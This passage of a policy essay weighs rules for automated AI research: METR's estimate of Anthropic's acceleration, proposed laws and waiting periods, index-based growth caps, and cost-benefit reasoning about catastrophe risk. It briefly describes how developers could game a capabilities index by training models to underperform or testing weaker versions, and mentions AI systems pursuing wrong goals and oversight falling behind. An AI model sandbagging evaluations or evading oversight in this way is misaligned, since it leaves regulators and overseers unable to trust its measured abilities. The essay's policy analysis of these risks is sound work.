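Evidence from Anthropic suggests the opposite. METR, the research group that investigated the Hugging Face attack, spent 11 weeks at the company. It estimated that Anthropic's models had improved about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and it found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026).

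Outsiders can't fully check these conclusions. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The company wanted to withhold information that could help other developers move faster. Much of the evidence also concerns tasks with clear answers, and progress on these may not carry over to messier work. Still, METR took no payment and saw far more than any other outsider has, so its estimate deserves more weight than either company's account of itself. Google may be at an earlier stage.

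Monitoring has therefore produced a warning, but it is less clear that anyone has to act on it. Anthropic's policy sets a threshold that is met when progress becomes twice as fast as before and AI plausibly caused the increase. The company has told investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold, while Cotra thinks it already has. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that its mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed a separate early-warning threshold.

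### The proposed limits

| Proposal | What it would limit | Status |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act | How fast capabilities grow, with required human oversight | House discussion draft |
| Human Control Over AI Act | Self-improving AI, which it would ban until federal safeguards exist | Bill planned by Representative Ro Khanna in September 2026 |
| California's recommendations | The development and use of RSI | Published in November 2026 |
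| California's SB 27 | The share of computing that five companies may use for self-improvement | Introduced on 7 December 2026 |
| Anthropic's proposal | Use of a new model to build the next one, for its first 60 to 90 days | Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version |

The SAFE AI Act leaves the permitted rate of growth to a federal regulator. Most of its measures would start after 18 months. In that time, models would gain 21 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a common measure of AI ability, if the recent trend of 14 points a year continued, or 42 points if that pace doubled.

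California's recommendations define recursive self-improvement (RSI) as an AI model designing its own successor without human input, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom Unveils Plan for Emergency AI Shutdown Powers and Mandatory Safety Standards* (2026). Read literally, this definition excludes everything companies do now. A company could avoid it by paying one person to approve each design, even if that person understood very little of it. Khanna's ban, which would carry criminal penalties (Stan, *'Civilizational extinction risk'*, 2026), will need a definition that avoids this problem.

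SB 27 would apply sooner because it limits computing power without waiting for full automation. It covers the five fastest-moving companies, and the state's emergency services office would adjust the limits every quarter, according to Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026). According to Mowshowitz's *RTFB* (2026), the bill also sets minimum spending on safety and security and delays the use of new models for AI research. It could also lead to limits on capability or the speed of progress. Mowshowitz supports the bill but says he would not have endorsed one like it a year ago, for fear that the state would implement it poorly or too aggressively.

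A cap on the share of computing a company may use for self-improvement would still let that research grow. Under a 20% cap, a company that doubled its data centres could also double its self-improvement research. Officials would also have to decide which experiments count towards the cap, since one that makes a model better at writing software makes it more useful to both customers and AI researchers.

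A waiting period is a simpler limit, and it is a design-level safeguard that gives people time to test a model before it influences its successor. Parekh (2026) reports in *AI* that Anthropic bars a new frontier model from helping to improve the next one for 14 days, and that the company is also delaying the main training of its next model by at least six weeks.

The company can keep using its older model during the wait. If the new model makes research twice as fast, a 60-day wait delays the successor by 30 days, because the older model does in 60 days what the new one would have done in 30. If the new model makes research ten times as fast, the delay is 54 days. A fixed wait therefore causes a longer delay the more the new model would speed up research. Anthropic's 14-day wait would cause a delay of about one week in the first case, but it gives outside testers little time.

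### What a growth cap would permit

Capping the growth of AI capabilities requires a way to measure it. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* combines many benchmarks into a single scale. In November 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174, beating the previous record of 169 set by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, according to *The Epoch Brief* of 11 November. The best score had been rising by about 14 points a year, so the 5-point gain equals about 4.3 months of growth at that rate (5 ÷ 14 × 12).

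A yearly cap of 14 points, starting from 174, would permit a model that scores 188. Developers progressing at 28 points a year would reach that score in six months. But the cap would also permit a 14-point jump in a single release, which would give testers no time to study the models in between. A quarterly cap of 3.5 points would prevent such a jump, but it would also have blocked Fable 5.2, at least until the next quarter.

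The law would also have to specify whether the cap on growth applies to each company separately or to the industry as a whole. Under separate caps, a developer whose best model scores 150 would need more than 20 months to reach 174, even though a model that capable is already on sale. This would protect the leader from competition and do very little to reduce the danger. A single limit on the highest score from any company would avoid this problem, but it would give companies a reason to race each other for whatever increase the limit still allowed.

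Whether a company has broken the cap can depend on the method of analysis. METR's estimate of Anthropic's acceleration ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how it analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 times when METR included other companies' models. Suppose the law allowed 20 points a year and the earlier rate was 14. A company would comply at 1.1 times that rate (15.4 points) and narrowly comply at 1.4 times (19.6 points), but would break the law at 1.9 times (26.6 points).

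A different index would cause similar disputes. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures. An average can also hide growth in the ability that matters most. If an index gave equal weight to general knowledge and skill at AI research, a company could gain 28 points in research and none in knowledge, and report a rise of 14.

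Companies could also train a model to do badly on the index, or test a weaker version. Even if companies don't cheat, the abilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure, according to *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). An index is good enough to show that something has changed and trigger an inspection, but it is too easy to dispute or manipulate to serve as a hard legal limit on its own.

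### Acting on an unknown probability

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who wrote *AI Snake Oil*, argue that estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe are too unreliable to justify restrictions. They say human extinction caused by AI would be so unlike earlier events that history provides no basis for estimating its probability. They also hold that the state should not limit freedom on the basis of "controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject".

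The forecasts disagree widely. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, 38 to 51% of respondents, depending on the question's wording, gave at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as extinction. Only 15% of those invited replied. In a forecasting tournament, the median expert put the chance of AI causing extinction by 2100 at 3%, while the median superforecaster, someone with an excellent record of prediction, put it at 0.38%. elmerdata notes that the two groups still disagreed after months of argument, despite incentives to agree.

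In *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation* (Lawfare, 2024), Tokson replied that governments regulate climate change and pandemics without exact probabilities, and that the freedom principle would invalidate much of existing law. He also thinks we can estimate the risk by multiplying the chances that someone builds AI far more capable than people, that its goals conflict with people's, and that this leads to extinction. There is evidence for each, such as AI systems that already pursue the wrong goal.

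Multiplying the three chances gives an unreliable estimate. If each is between 10% and 50%, the result is between 0.1% and 12.5%, a 125-fold range. Engineers can make more reliable estimates for reactors because they have failure records for the parts.

When p is unknown, the p × L test can still work backward from a safeguard's cost to the lowest p that would justify it. Suppose a catastrophe would cost $1 quadrillion (about 110 million deaths at $9.1 million each) and monitoring averts half of the expected loss. If a year of frontier progress is worth $100 billion, a 60-day wait once a year that delays progress by 30 days costs about $8 billion, and a cap that halves progress costs $50 billion.

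| Limit | Yearly cost | Lowest yearly chance that justifies it, if it averts 10% of the remaining loss | The same, if it averts 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60-day wait | $8 billion | 1 in 6,250 | 1 in 625 |
| Cap that halves progress | $50 billion | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 |

The tournament's experts put the chance of an AI catastrophe short of extinction by 2100 at 12%, and its superforecasters put it at 2.13%. Spread evenly over the 78 years after the 2022 tournament, these come to about 1 in 610 and 1 in 3,600 per year. If the limits avert 10% of the remaining loss, the wait passes on both estimates, but the cap passes only on the experts'. If they avert 1%, the wait barely passes on the experts' estimate, and the cap fails on both.

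Narayanan and Kapoor are therefore right about burdensome limits, because the value of those limits depends on which guess about p one believes. Their argument is weaker against limits that impose little burden. Refusing to act until p is known treats it as zero, and neither group of forecasters believes it is zero. Spreading the risk evenly over time is also crude, since the danger may be greatest in the few years when AI first takes over its own development.

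Tokson prefers "maximin", which means choosing the policy with the best worst-case outcome. Strict maximin can't distinguish a policy that only makes extinction less likely from doing nothing, because the worst case is the same. Maximin would also justify any cost without some limit, and Tokson limits his version to policies that reduce a meaningful risk. His version therefore depends on p and r, even though maximin seems to avoid the need for p.

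In *Algorithmic Black Swans*, an article on rare, extreme and unexpected harms from AI, Noam Kolt makes a more modest proposal to keep cost-benefit analysis but give more weight to the worst outcomes. In the example, the $50 billion cap would pass even on the superforecasters' estimate if the catastrophic loss were counted four times, but not if it were counted three times. The weight is a value judgment, and lawmakers should state it openly because it can decide the result. Kolt also recommends a varied set of safeguards that are unlikely to fail together, which is useful advice whatever p is.

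Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, go further and argue that international law already obliges states to take precautions against extinction by AI, even without scientific certainty. Such a duty, like precaution in general, would not determine which safeguard to choose. *Finding the Evidence for Evidence-Based AI Regulations* (Center for AI Policy, 2024) proposes that officials who know too little to set safety requirements first require companies to report the missing information. Reporting costs little and makes later estimates of p and r less speculative.

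### A hazard that people choose to create

Elmerdata argues that the comparison between AI and earthquakes fails because people can decline to build an AI system, but nobody can prevent an earthquake. The companies that work on AI safety also make AI more capable, whereas strengthening a house doesn't make the fault beneath it more dangerous. Engineers can also learn from one earthquake before the next, but a loss of control over AI might allow no second attempt.

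The objection is right that p is not fixed for AI. It depends partly on how quickly companies proceed, so a government can reduce the danger by slowing them down. Not building the next model is also a safeguard in the p × L test, with an r close to 1 if everyone complies and a cost equal to all the benefits given up. An analysis should therefore consider this option alongside ways to make the next model safer.

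Automated AI research differs less from earthquakes than it seems to. People can't stop the ground shaking, but they choose to put apartment blocks on it, and building codes regulate that choice. Nuclear reactors are an even closer comparison, since a government can refuse to license them. Comparing AI with natural hazards is therefore still useful for judging warning time, cost and feasibility. The comparison is misleading only if people conclude that they have to accept the AI hazard and adapt to it.

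The case for regulation is also stronger because people choose to build these systems. The builders receive much of the profit, while people who never agreed to the risk share the harm. But many separate actors make that choice. If the United States stops, it still faces the danger from systems that others build, much as a city faces an earthquake it can't prevent.

### Lost benefits, rivals and inspection

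Slower progress can lead to deaths as well as financial losses. If each year's new models led to a treatment that saves 100,000 lives a year, delaying that treatment by 30 days would result in about 8,200 more deaths. In the earlier example, a wait that averts 10% of the remaining loss saves about 9,000 lives a year on the experts' estimate but only 1,500 on the superforecasters'. A wait is therefore hard to justify on the lower estimate if AI research produces such treatments regularly. But the wait applies only to building a new model's successor. Hospitals and laboratories could use the new model in the meantime, so much of the medical benefit would arrive on time.

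Foreign competition mainly reduces r. Suppose American developers lead by 7 points, or six months at the recent trend. If a cap halves their growth to 7 points a year and a foreign rival continues at 14, the rival catches up in a year. After that, the cap no longer limits the most capable models. The lead might last longer if the rival depends on copying American models, because slowing American developers would then slow the rival too. Ginns and colleagues conclude that a moratorium would work only if every leading developer in every major jurisdiction joined and others could verify compliance, and they don't expect such an agreement. A short wait uses up much less of the lead, so one country can more easily adopt it alone.

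Verification would need few people. METR's work at Anthropic took the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff for 11 weeks. Repeating it every quarter at five companies would take about 550 weeks of work a year, or roughly a dozen full-time inspectors. Access is harder, because the best evidence about automated research is also what companies most want to hide from competitors. A law could give inspectors access to the full evidence and punish them for leaking it. Verification between countries would require each government to let outsiders examine some of its most valuable secrets.

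Inspectors also need more than test scores. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes measuring how much research AI does, whether safety work advances as quickly as capabilities, and whether oversight keeps up. For example, a regulator could require companies to report the share of AI-made changes that a person examined before use. A fall in that share from 50% to 5% in a year would be a clearer sign of danger than a few extra points on an index.

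### Verdict

Nobody knows how likely automated research is to lead to a catastrophe, and informed estimates differ several-fold. A rule can target the few companies at the frontier, but one country's law can't bind their foreign rivals. Monitoring has given months of warning so far, but the time to respond will shrink if progress keeps accelerating. Reporting is cheap and a short wait is fairly cheap, while a cap on growth could cost tens of billions of dollars a year in lost benefits. Inspectors can check that a company has waited, but companies could dispute or manipulate an index-based cap. Automated AI research therefore warrants mandatory reporting with outside inspection, and a mandatory wait for independent testing before a new frontier model helps to build its successor. Governments should also prepare a cap on growth to use if inspections show that human oversight is falling behind,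 and seek agreement with other countries to make the cap effective.
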